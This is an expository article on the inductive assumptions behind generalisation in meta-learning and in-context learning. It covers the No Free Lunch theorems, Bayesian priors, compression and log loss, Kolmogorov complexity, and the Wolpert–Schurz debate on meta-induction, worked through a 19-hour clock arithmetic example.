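# Inductive Assumptions Behind Generalisation in In-Context Learning and Meta-Learning

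## Learning from examples, learning across tasks, and learning in context

Machine learning builds programs that predict new cases from old ones, and generalisation is success on the new cases. A program that only stores its examples can repeat them perfectly but cannot make a prediction for an input it has not seen. Every learning program must therefore go beyond its data, and there is always more than one way to do so. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer some predictions on unseen cases over others that fit its data equally well.

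For much of the field's history, people chose that bias by hand. *Meta-learning* instead fits a learning procedure to many earlier problems, and *in-context learning* is a trained model's ability to learn a new problem from a few examples in its input. Both often work, but it is harder to explain why experience with earlier problems should help with the next one. Attempts to explain this draw on statistics, information theory and the theory of computation.

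### A small prediction problem

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, pose a problem small enough to check by hand. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. Arithmetic wraps around, as on a clock with 19 hours, so 18 + 3 = 2. The learner sees three training examples, in which 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8, and 11 gives 11. It must then predict what 0 gives.

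Most people say 0, because the function f₁(x) = x fits the examples. But f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits them, and it gives 9. Because 19 is prime, the extra term in f₂ is zero only at 4, 8 and 11, so the two functions agree on all the training data but differ on all 16 remaining inputs.

A learner usually searches a restricted set of functions, its *hypothesis class*. Suppose the class is all polynomials up to degree three, of which there are 19⁴ = 130,321. Exactly 19 of them pass through the three training points, and those 19 give 19 different answers at input 0. The good fit is no evidence for any of them, because some cubic would have matched whatever three labels the learner had seen. If the truth is f₁ and the learner settles on f₂, it makes no errors in training and errs on all 16 unseen inputs. Error on new data minus error on the training data is the *generalisation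 gap*, and a learner with a large gap has *overfitted*. (Error on the unseen inputs alone is the *off-training-set error*.)

Straight lines are a much smaller class, with 361 members. Three arbitrary labels would fall on a line only once in 19 times, so a perfect fit is now somewhat surprising. Learning theory generalises this into a guarantee that, with a small class, error on the training data is probably close to error on fresh data from the same source. But a small class may contain nothing close to the true function, and then error is high even on the training data, which is called *underfitting*. Ebtekar and colleagues construct a second class of 361 functions, of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which includes f₂. No member of it agrees with any straight line on more than three inputs. A fourth example therefore rules out every function in this second class if the true function is f₁,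 and every straight line if it is f₂.

The guarantee for small classes holds only if the class is chosen before seeing the data. The second class appears to violate this requirement because its leading terms come from a function built around the data, but somebody could have chosen the same class beforehand, and the mathematics would then be the same for both classes. Low polynomial degree is not a safe rule either. The step function that returns 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for the rest is easy to describe, but it has ten zeros, so only a polynomial of degree ten or more can match it.

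### Bias in the learner, assumption about the world

A learner's preference for straight lines is an inductive bias. This bias helps only if the true function is a straight line. That claim about the world, which may be false, is the *inductive assumption*.

Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, give the example of a learner that must work out which toy blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube that stays and a small red sphere that rolls off. A learner that prefers size and colour concludes that small blue blocks are stable, while a learner restricted to shape concludes that cubes are. When the next block is a small blue sphere, the learner restricted to shape correctly predicts that it will roll off, though the first two blocks fit both rules equally well. Its prediction was right because shape determines whether a block rolls.

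The choice of hypothesis class is only part of a learner's bias, since two learners with the same class and the same data can still return different functions. Gordon and desJardins call this choice the representational part and add a procedural part, which governs the order in which the learner searches the class. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Raymond, 2025) illustrates the first with a regression problem restricted to linear functions, and the second with the choice between squared and absolute error.

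Writers often use "inductive bias" for both the preference and the claim. Riddle (1998), for instance, defines it as a minimal set of assertions that, together with the training data, account for the algorithm's classifications. For one classic algorithm, the assertion is that the target lies in the hypothesis space. This usage hides the fact that the preference and the claim need different evidence. We can identify a learner's preference by examining the learner, but that won't show whether the preference suits the world. The difference matters because, under the No Free Lunch theorem, no bias beats guessing when performance is averaged equally over every possible target function.

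### Two nested loops

Meta-learning is an attempt to learn the inductive bias from experience. That experience consists of *tasks*, each a learning problem with its own data source and target function. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes the process as one optimisation inside another. Here, θ denotes the parameters of the model that handles a single task, and ω denotes the settings that determine how the learner learns.

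- Inner loop, for each task i: θᵢ(ω) = the θ that minimises the loss on task i's training examples, with ω fixed.
- Outer loop, over all tasks: choose the ω that minimises the sum, over i, of the loss of θᵢ(ω) on task i's validation examples.

The validation examples belong to the same tasks, but the inner loop never trains on them, so the outer loop selects for settings that generalise within a task. The inner loop depends on ω but cannot change it. According to Hospedales and colleagues, ω might be the starting values of a network's weights, the strength of a penalty on complicated solutions, or the loss function itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "meta-test phase" for the trial that follows both loops, on a task that was not used in training.

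In the 19-hour clock example, suppose the system already has examples from 50 functions, all of them straight lines, and ω switches between the two classes of 361 functions. For each function, the inner loop picks the member of the current class that best fits a few examples, and the outer loop counts the mistakes on the validation examples. When ω is set to lines, there are no mistakes, because two examples determine a line. When it is set to the other class, nearly every validation answer is wrong. The outer loop therefore selects lines, and when given the examples 4, 8 and 11 from function 51, the system answers 0.

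The learner has now acquired from experience the preference that a human reader brought to the problem from the start. Whether its answer is right depends on whether function 51 is like the first 50. Researchers usually express this by assuming that training and test tasks come from a single *task distribution*, which is also an inductive assumption, but about tasks. Hospedales and colleagues call it *meta-overfitting* when ω ties the inner learner too closely to solutions of the training tasks, which they describe as relatively common when those tasks are few.

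The inner loop can work without a search. In another of their examples, a function with parameters ω takes in a whole training set and returns the weights of a linear regression. The outer loop trains this function over many regression tasks. All the slow optimisation happens during meta-training, so a new task requires only one evaluation of the function.

### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning has this single-pass form. A sequence model is a network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A language model does this for text, which is split into word-sized or smaller pieces called tokens. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", and ends with "goodbye". A model that continues with "au revoir" has inferred the relation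 between the pairs and applied it to a new word, without any change to its weights.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) locates both loops in a single network. The network's weights, φ, define a learning procedure T that turns the examples in the prompt so far, D, into a predictor θ = T(D; φ). The network holds θ in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing the prompt, and uses it to assign probabilities to the next item. The outer loop is pre-training, which adjusts φ over a vast number of sequences. The inner loop computes θ afresh for each prompt, and θ is discarded afterwards.

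This description fits any sequence model, good or bad, so it does not by itself show that T is a sensible learner. That depends on what pre-training has put into φ. On one account, the network approximates Bayesian inference, with the training tasks as the prior. It is also uncertain how much a model learns from a given prompt. Lampinen and colleagues point to cases in which models still perform accurately when the answers in the prompt are random, and suggest that a model that seems to learn a new task may often be recovering one from training.

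Researchers use the term "in-context learning" in different ways. Lampinen and colleagues hold that any data in which earlier context helps to predict what comes later will produce some kind of in-context learning. Their definition includes following written instructions, taking on a role assigned in the prompt, and even working out which noun a pronoun refers to. Elmoznino and colleagues exclude instruction-following and use the term only for learning from a set of examples in the prompt, which is the sense relevant here.

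### Probabilities, bits and programs

A hypothesis class either includes a function or excludes it, whereas Bayesian methods give each hypothesis a weight. The *prior* is the set of weights before any data are seen. The *posterior* is the set of weights after each has been multiplied by the probability its hypothesis gave to the data and all have been rescaled to sum to one. The *posterior predictive* is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, stress that the prior is an input to the method just as the data are, because the method has no defined output without it.

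A prior for the 19-hour clock could put half its weight on f₁ and spread the other half evenly over all functions. The f₁ half gives the three training labels a probability of 1, while the evenly spread half gives them a probability of 1 in 6,859. The posterior weight of the f₁ half is therefore 6,859/6,860, and the posterior predictive probability of the answer 0 is 99.986%. If f₂ replaces f₁ in the prior, the answer 9 gets the same probability. If the whole prior is spread evenly, the probability of each answer stays at 1 in 19 no matter how many examples are given.

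*Log loss* scores such forecasts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the actual outcome, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/19 gives 4.25 bits. Confident mistakes produce large losses. For example, the predictor that put half its prior on f₁ has a loss of 0.0002 bits if the answer at input 0 is 0, and 17 bits if it is 9.

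Bits are also the unit of file size, and the two uses are related. The *code length* of a message is the number of binary digits needed to transmit it so that the receiver can restore it exactly. Arithmetic coding converts any predictor into a code. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the four-letter message "AIXI". Sender and receiver share a predictor and start with the interval from 0 to 1. They divide it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. "A" has probability 0.45 and gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45. They then divide that stretch among the possible second letters. "I" has probability 0.6 after "A" and gets the stretch from 0.09 to 0.36, whose width is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. After the last letter, the width of the remaining interval is the product of all the probabilities, which is the probability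 the predictor gave to the whole message. The sender then transmits a binary fraction that identifies this interval, here 0101010.

Each further binary digit halves the region that a fraction picks out, so an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w digits. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Hence

code length ≈ −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

and the right-hand side is the predictor's total log loss. Rounding adds less than two bits for the entire message. The three clock labels take 12.7 bits with the evenly spread prior and 1 bit with the prior that favours f₁. *Ranking LLMs by compression* (2024) uses the identity to obtain compressed sizes directly from a language model's probabilities, without running a compressor at all.

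A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. If one more symbol makes a compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that symbol a probability of 1/8. Under log loss, then, predicting well and compressing well are the same thing. But this equivalence holds for poor predictors as well as good ones, and it gives no reason to choose one prior over another. It also assumes that the receiver already has the predictor. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that, strictly, the total should include the bits that encode the model's parameters. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its original size, but the total rose to 1,408.9% when they counted the parameters.

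The *entropy* of a source measures how uncertain its outcome is, and equals the average log loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. *Mutual information* is how much knowing one random quantity lowers the entropy of another. If the clock function is a line picked at random, the labels at 4 and 8 determine the label at 0, so the mutual information between that pair and the label at 0 is the full 4.25 bits. If the function is picked at random from all possible functions, the mutual information is zero.

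All these quantities presuppose probabilities, but *Kolmogorov complexity* is defined for a single object without them. It is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs the object. A million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a complexity of at most 144 bits in Python, because the 18-character program print('01'*500000) outputs them. A million coin tosses will almost certainly need a program of about a million bits. As Elmoznino and colleagues point out, nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, though any program that outputs the object gives an upper limit. Complexity also depends on the language, so in one with a one-character command for f₂, f₂ would count as simpler than nearly every straight line.

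## What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

"No Free Lunch theorem" refers to a family of results about what a learner can achieve without assumptions. All of them start from the fact that the labels a learner has seen do not logically constrain the labels it has not seen. They prove different things about error, and part of the dispute over their importance comes from treating them as a single theorem.

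### Counting the functions that fit

With n possible inputs and k possible labels, there are kⁿ functions that assign one label to each input. If the learner knows the true labels of m inputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit these data, because a fitting function must match the m known labels but can assign any of the k labels to each of the other inputs. Fixing the label of any one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 free inputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the fitting functions give that input the chosen label. This number is the same whichever label we choose. Each label is therefore the prediction of exactly one in k of the fitting functions, which completes the proof.

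Ebtekar and colleagues apply the count to the 19-hour clock. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶), including f₁ and f₂, fit the three training examples. For each possible answer at input 0, about 15 quintillion (19¹⁵) of these functions give that answer. More data would reduce the totals but not change the proportions. Even with 18 of the 19 labels known, 19 functions fit, one for each possible answer at the remaining input.

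A learner that works only from the examples gets the same information whichever of these functions is the true one, so it responds to all of them the same way. If it names one answer at input 0, it is right for one function in 19, however well it fits the examples.

Testing candidate functions on held-back data does not by itself help a learner generalise. Suppose a learner draws functions at random from those that fit the three examples, and checks each on four further inputs with known labels. A random function passes with probability 1 in 130,321, so after enough attempts one will pass. But its answers on the remaining 12 inputs are still uniformly random, because the test constrained only those four. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that human scientists do better because they choose which hypotheses to test, and their inductive bias enters through this choice.

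### What a small hypothesis class leaves open

The second class of 361 functions on the clock, the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², comes from adding x³ − 4x² to every straight line. Adding any other function g to every line also gives a class of the same size, and this class contains g because the constant 0 is one of the lines. Every function on the clock therefore belongs to a class as small as the straight lines, so size alone gives no reason to prefer one of these classes to another.

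Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the standard measures of a class's flexibility cannot distinguish such classes either. For yes/no classifiers the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Reversing every member's answers on some chosen inputs leaves the VC dimension unchanged. If the class could produce every labelling of a set of inputs before, it still can, because the reversal only rearranges those labellings. However, a class that contained the true function may contain nothing close to it after the reversal. The Natarajan dimension, a counterpart for more than two labels, has the same property, so it is equal for the two classes on the clock.

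The textbook generalisation bound for linear functions depends only on the radius of the set of weight vectors. It seems to favour small weights because it is usually stated in terms of the longest weight vector in the class. But the proof works equally well after subtracting a fixed vector from all the weights, so a ball around any point gives the same guarantee as a ball of the same radius around zero. Bounds of this kind limit the generalisation gap, but they don't show which class will have a low training error.

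### Three theorems under one name

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) and *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) prove the best-known version of the theorem, which averages over all targets. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a version about the worst target for a given learner. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) derives a third version from the fact that random labels are incompressible.

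| Theorem | Targets considered | Error counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolpert; Schaffer | All targets, with equal weight | Wrong answers on unseen inputs only | Every learner averages 1/2 on yes/no problems |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | One bad target for each learner | Wrong answers on all inputs | Error of at least 1/8, with probability at least 1/7 |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Uniformly random labels | Log loss on the dataset itself | With high probability, no short classifier does much better than guessing |

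Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the averaged version with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. If a learner has the labels of six kinds, the other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, one of the four labellings makes both predictions right, one makes both wrong, and two make exactly one right, so the average error on these two kinds is 1/2. The original theorem also covers targets that involve chance, where each kind of bowl has its own probability of being tasty. The average then treats all values of that probability as equally likely, and the error is still 1/2, even if some kinds of bowl turn up much more often than others.

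The equality also applies to methods for choosing among learners, including unreasonable ones. Cross-validation picks the learner with the fewest errors on held-out data. Wolpert's "anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the most, yet both methods have the same average error on unseen inputs.

This version depends on scoring each prediction only as right or wrong. In a working paper on the same subject, Wolpert notes that under other loss functions, such as squared error, some learners do have an advantage before any data arrive. For example, if a label is 0 or 1 with equal chances, a learner that always predicts 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4, whereas one that predicts 0 or 1 averages 1/2. Under log loss, averaged over all functions on the 19-hour clock, the best forecaster ignores the training data and gives every answer a probability of 1/19, which results in a loss of 4.25 bits per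 unseen input.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a worst-case version of the theorem, without averaging over targets. It applies to yes/no labels when the training set is smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For every learner, there is a target function and a distribution of inputs on which the learner's error on fresh data is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A learner that ignores the data and always returns that target function would make no errors on it.

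Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give the core of the proof. Suppose there are 2m equally likely inputs, each labelled by a coin toss. The m training examples include at most half of the inputs, so a fresh input is unseen with probability at least 1/2, and the learner mislabels an unseen input half the time. Its expected error is therefore at least 1/4. This is an average over all possible labellings, so at least one labelling gives an expected error of 1/4 or more. On that labelling, the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise its expected value would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

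The proof uses a uniform average only to show that a bad target exists, and the theorem does not establish how common bad targets are. The constants can be improved. *No free lunch theorems*, a page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, gives a version in which the expected error is as close to 1/2 as one likes. A larger set of possible inputs brings the error closer to 1/2. For example, with 1,000 examples and a million equally likely inputs, at least 99.9% of the inputs are unseen, and the expected error is at least 0.4995. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised the textbook theorem so that a computer can check the proof.

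Goldblum and colleagues consider n inputs whose labels come at random from C classes. One way to write down the labels is to give a program for some classifier, and then to encode the labels with that classifier's probabilities. If the classifier predicts the labels well, the description is short. But there are fewer than 2ᵇ⁺¹ programs of at most b bits and Cⁿ possible labellings, so nearly all labellings lack a description much shorter than n log₂ C bits. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

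average log loss of p ≥ log₂ C − [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c] / n.

The loss here is in bits per label, K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. With a million labels from two classes, guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per label. If we ignore c, a classifier with a 100,000-bit program can reduce this to about 0.9 bits at best, except with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The inequality holds even if we choose the classifier after seeing the labels, so it also limits how well the classifier can fit the training data. It does not restrict a classifier whose program is longer than a million bits, since such a program can store all the labels.

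### The dispute over the uniform average

Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law but object that it adds up performance over all targets without regard to how probable each one is, which makes it relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of a sequence of a million 1s. If all sequences are equally likely, the next digit is still as likely to be 0 as 1. In such a world, past cases carry no information about new ones, and a learner can't be faulted for doing as badly as every other.

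Real datasets do not look like uniform samples. Ordinary software compresses real text and audio so well that Goldblum and colleagues reject the hypothesis of uniform sampling with extreme confidence. But this evidence covers only data already collected. A source could be orderly for its first million digits and random afterwards, and no test on those digits would reveal the change. Ruling this out requires assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

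Wolpert anticipated the objection. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report his reply that unequal weights on the targets could favour learner B as easily as learner A, since each wins under equally many weightings. He therefore regarded the uniform case as the average case rather than an unusual one, and held that anyone who uses a particular algorithm must show that the true weights suit it. Wolpert's early paper *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* similarly argues that anyone who fits a function to a training set and relies on it elsewhere has implicitly made an assumption about the physical universe.

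Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert's critics conceded too much when they answered him with conjectures about regularities in the world. Wolpert's reply averages uniformly over all weightings, so it is open to the same objection as his original uniform average. A uniform distribution is also not neutral. They cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who points out that a uniform distribution over infinite binary sequences gives probability 1 to sequences that no program can compute and that contain half 1s in the long run. Someone who adopts it is certain in advance that the world has no pattern for a learner to find. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view, Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution, and he has not done so.

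This seems right as a criticism of the claim that all learners are equivalent. But the criticism does not provide a distribution under which any particular learner does well, and anyone who relies on such a distribution is making an inductive assumption, as Wolpert said. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker result that involves no weights: for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. The textbook theorem is one instance of this result.

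The weaker result does not imply that all learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Belot (2021), who shows that for every computable rule for predicting infinite binary sequences, another succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases too. Some rules are therefore strictly better than others, but none is best. The weaker result also leaves open whether the situations in which a learner fails matter. Goldblum and colleagues point out that failure on a target is harmless if nobody ever needs to learn it.

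### Algorithms that take a model as an input

The theorem covers only algorithms that work "from data alone", which excludes more methods than it may seem to. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call an algorithm *data-only* if it is a function from training sets to conclusions. Many standard methods are *model-dependent*, meaning they also need a second input. Bayesian inference needs a prior. *Empirical risk minimisation* needs a hypothesis class F, from which it returns the member with the fewest training errors. Because the method does not fix F, asking what kind of world suits it makes sense only once someone has supplied a class.

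It does come with a guarantee for whatever class the user supplies. If F is finite and the n examples are independent draws from one source, then

expected error of the chosen function ≤ error of the best function in F + √(ln |F| / 2n),

where error includes inputs that appeared in training. The chance that one function's training error is far from its true error falls exponentially with n. Allowing for all the functions in F multiplies that chance by at most |F|, which is why only the logarithm of |F| appears in the bound. With a million candidate functions and 10,000 examples, the extra term is 0.026.

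The opposite method returns the function in F with the most training errors, which comes within the same 0.026 of the *worst* function. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that a user with reason to believe in the class also has reason to use empirical risk minimisation with it, and has no comparable reason to use the opposite method. They extend the argument to cross-validation, which in a simple version trains several algorithms on half the data and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other half. With 1,000 algorithms and 10,000 examples, the expected error of the chosen algorithm is at most 0.026 above that of the best algorithm trained on half the data.

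These guarantees appear to contradict Wolpert's theorem, under which each method and its opposite have the same average error. Wolpert also denies that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set together make a low off-training-set error probable. The two definitions of error often hardly differ, so they often can't explain the apparent contradiction. For example, 40 yes/no features give about a trillion possible inputs. If all are equally likely, then even after a million training examples, the expected error on all inputs differs from the expected error on unseen inputs by less than one in a million.

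Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict by looking at the class itself. Under the uniform average, the best and the worst function in F both have an expected error close to 1/2. In the example with a million functions, both are within about 0.026 of 1/2. Minimising and maximising training error therefore select equally useless functions, so both guarantees hold even though neither method learns anything. Wolpert's other claim concerns cases where the training error is already low. When every target is equally likely, a small class almost never achieves a low training error on a large sample, and any such fit is a coincidence.

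If a method is justified only relative to a model, the model still needs justification, and so does the assumption that the examples are independent draws from one source. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that every inference from past to future relies on the uniformity of nature, which we could establish only by another inference of the same kind. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's reply that even if every inference needs some assumption, it does not follow that they all need the same one. The assumption behind a spam filter can differ from the one behind a weather forecast, and people can examine each separately. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this may only replace Hume's circle with a regress, because the evidence for a local assumption depends on further assumptions.

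The distinction between algorithm and model is least clear for deep neural networks. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, so its hypothesis class is far too large to express a useful bias. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find particular kinds. The bias therefore lies partly in the algorithm, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no crisp separation is possible. In in-context learning, the weights are fixed after pre-training and the network's only input is the prompt. The network is then a data-only algorithm, so the theorem applies to it in full.

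### Whether each problem needs its own learner

The theorem does not support designing a learner by hand for each new problem, though people often cite it as a reason to do so. A person who looks at the data and then picks a method by a fixed rule is part of a larger procedure that uses only the data, and that procedure has its own targets on which it does badly. If the person chooses better than an automatic method would, it is because they use knowledge from outside the data, and the same knowledge may suit many problems. Wolpert himself wrote that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice.

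Choosing automatically among a great many learners also carries less risk of overfitting the validation set than one might expect. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if one model is chosen from 100 million using 20,000 validation examples, its test error will exceed its validation error by less than 3.4 percentage points with a probability above 99%. (The formula they use gives an even smaller gap, about 2.4 points.) But the calculation limits only this gap, so all 100 million models could still have a high validation error.

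They also argue for a single flexible learner with a mild preference for simple solutions, such as a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the square of each term's degree. This polynomial does at least as well as a low-degree one when data are scarce, and as well as an unpenalised high-degree one when data are plentiful. Such a learner still has an inductive bias, and a preference for low degree would work poorly for the step function on the 19-hour clock. The theorem allows one learner to succeed on every problem that people actually give it, provided those problems share a structure that suits its bias. Success on earlier problems is the obvious evidence for such a structure, but the counting argument also applies to sequences of problems.

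## Why experience with other tasks does not remove the need for assumptions

The natural reply to the No Free Lunch theorem is that a learner can find out from earlier tasks which bias works, provided, as Raymond puts it, that the tasks are related. This reply depends on what "related" means. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, without some assumption about how tasks are related, even a complete record of the earlier ones gives no information about the next.

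### Treating each task as a single label

The proof applies the single-task count to sequences of tasks. Suppose there are N tasks, each with a target function from n inputs to k labels. There are kⁿ such functions, which we can number. A history of tasks is then a function from each position in the sequence to the number of the target function at that position. A learner that has seen the first m tasks has seen m labels of this larger function, and the next position is an unseen input. So kⁿ⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ histories agree with what the learner has seen. For each of the kⁿ functions, exactly kⁿ⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹⁾ of those histories have it as the next task.

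Suppose there are three tasks, each a function that assigns a label, 0 or 1, to each of two inputs, a and b. If we write each function as the label of a followed by the label of b, the four possible functions are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so there are 4³ = 64 possible histories of three tasks. If the first two tasks are 00 and 11, four histories remain, each with a different third task.

| Third task | Same label for a and b, as in the first two tasks | Still possible if a has label 1 |
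|---|---|---|
| 00 | Yes | No |
| 01 | No | No |
| 10 | No | Yes |
| 11 | Yes | Yes |

A meta-learner that had learned the regularity in the first two tasks would predict 1 for b after seeing that a has label 1 in the third. But 10 and 11 both still fit, so the prediction is right in one of the two remaining histories and wrong in the other. Even if the first two tasks had been identical, both 01, then 01 would still be only one of four equally represented candidates for the third.

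The meta-learner that saw 50 straight lines on the 19-hour clock is in the same position. Each of the 19¹⁹ functions appears equally often among the possible continuations, and only 361 of them are straight lines. After function 51 has returned 4, 8 and 11 for the inputs 4, 8 and 11, one in 19 of the functions that still fit returns 0 for input 0, the same fraction as if the learner had never seen the first 50 tasks. The theorem assumes that each past task reveals its whole function, which favours the learner, because a real meta-learner usually gets only some examples of each.

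Adding another level does not help, because a system that learns which meta-learner to trust still works from a history, and the count applies to that history too. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) notes informally that a procedure for deciding whether another procedure is adequate is itself a procedure. It also cites Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1955 that we choose the respects in which we expect the future to resemble the past, and that we cannot certify that choice by induction. For example, fifty straight lines fit the rule "every task is a straight line" and the rule "the first 50 tasks are straight lines, and the rest are cubics that begin with x³ − 4x²" equally well.

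### Natural selection as a learner

Evolution may have supplied the bias. Our distant ancestors presumably knew very little, yet billions of years of selection have produced animals that learn well, which looks like learning from true ignorance. Ebtekar and colleagues examine this idea with a toy population on the 19-hour clock. Each creature's genes fix the function it computes for life. Every day, all the creatures receive the same input x, and only those whose function returns x survive. The population is infinite and contains every function from the start, so the model needs no mutations.

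On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population is spread evenly over all functions, one creature in 19 survives each day, so one in 6,859 remains after three days. Although every survivor has a perfect record, again only one in 19 survives the new input on day four. This selection follows the same arithmetic as Bayesian updating, with the initial population as the prior and the survivors as the posterior.

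Now suppose that half of the initial creatures compute f₁(x) = x and the other half are spread evenly. After three days nearly all the survivors compute f₁, and 99.986% of them survive day four. The Bayesian forecaster with half its prior on f₁ reached the same figure from the same three examples. Selection multiplied an advantage that f₁ already had in the initial population. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the starting point in real biology was never uniform, because simple molecular machinery computes some functions far more readily than others.

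The rule for survival never changes in this model, yet the descendants of an evenly spread population still do no better than chance. A future that resembles the past is therefore not enough by itself for successful generalisation.

### Weighting methods by their past success

Gerhard Schurz, the critic of uniform distributions, tries to justify induction without assuming that the world is regular. In *meta-induction*, a forecaster averages the predictions of every method available to it, giving more weight to methods that have done well so far. A forecaster that instead copies whichever method has done best so far can do worse than all of them. For example, one method might always predict 0 and another always predict 1, with the forecaster copying the first whenever they are tied. If the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, the forecaster is wrong every time, while each method is right half the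 time.

Averaging the methods' forecasts avoids this. Suppose each outcome is 0 or 1, each forecast is a number from 0 to 1, and the loss is the distance between them. A forecaster's *regret* is its total loss minus a rival's on the same outcomes. One standard scheme takes a weighted average, in which a method's weight shrinks exponentially as its total loss grows. With K methods and n rounds, the scheme's regret against the best method is at most √(n ln K / 2), whatever the outcomes. For two methods and 100 rounds, this limit is 5.9. Because the limit grows more slowly than n, the limit on regret per round shrinks towards zero.

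This guarantee assumes nothing about the sequence, so it appears to contradict the No Free Lunch theorem. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, responds by translating the problem into supervised learning, where rounds become inputs, outcomes become labels, and the next round is an unseen input. Every forecaster then has an expected loss of 1/2 per round, averaged over all sequences. This also holds for graded forecasts with this loss. For example, a forecast of 0.9 loses 0.1 if the outcome is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0, which averages 1/2.

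Both results are true, and they don't conflict because they concern different quantities. The theorem is about one forecaster's loss, averaged over all sequences. Regret is the difference between two forecasters' losses on the same sequence. Wolpert calls this a head-to-head comparison and accepts that some algorithms have real advantages in such comparisons.

Over all sequences of 100 outcomes, the constant methods "always 0" and "always 1" and the meta-inductive forecaster each have an average loss of 50. The better of the two constant methods, picked in hindsight for each sequence, averages only 46.0, because one label usually turns up a little more often than the other. Every possible forecaster therefore has an average regret of about 4.0 against the better constant method, which is below the limit of 5.9 on the meta-inductive forecaster's regret. On a sequence with 90 ones, "always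 1" loses 10, so the meta-inductive forecaster loses at most 15.9. Its losses are slightly above 50 on sequences where the labels are nearly balanced, and these sequences are common enough to cancel its gains on lopsided ones. Fewer than one sequence in a million has 75 or more of either label.

How much the rare sequences matter depends on the probability assigned to them. If every number of ones from 0 to 100 were equally probable, more than half the total probability would fall on sequences with at least 75 of one label. Wolpert takes Schurz to favour this prior, and objects that statistical physics rests on a uniform distribution over patterns. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), Schurz denies favouring it and holds that meta-induction needs no particular prior. He objects that the uniform distribution gives probability zero to all the worlds in which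 meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run, and this objection applies here too. In his view, those are the only worlds where intelligent prediction has a chance of succeeding.

Wolpert and Schurz also disagree about what the guarantee covers. Wolpert considers one learner that always predicts the most common training label and another that always predicts the least common. If cross-validation and anti-cross-validation each choose between these two learners, they make opposite predictions, so their error rates on unseen inputs add up to 1. On a constant target, anti-cross-validation is always wrong. Since its average error rate over all targets is 1/2, it must beat chance under some other prior, and under that prior cross-validation does worse than chance. Wolpert concludes that no method is guaranteed to succeed whenever some other method does. Schurz accepts the construction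 but replies that the meta-inductive method in it has no access to its rival's predictions. With that access, its success rate converges to the rival's wherever the rival is best.

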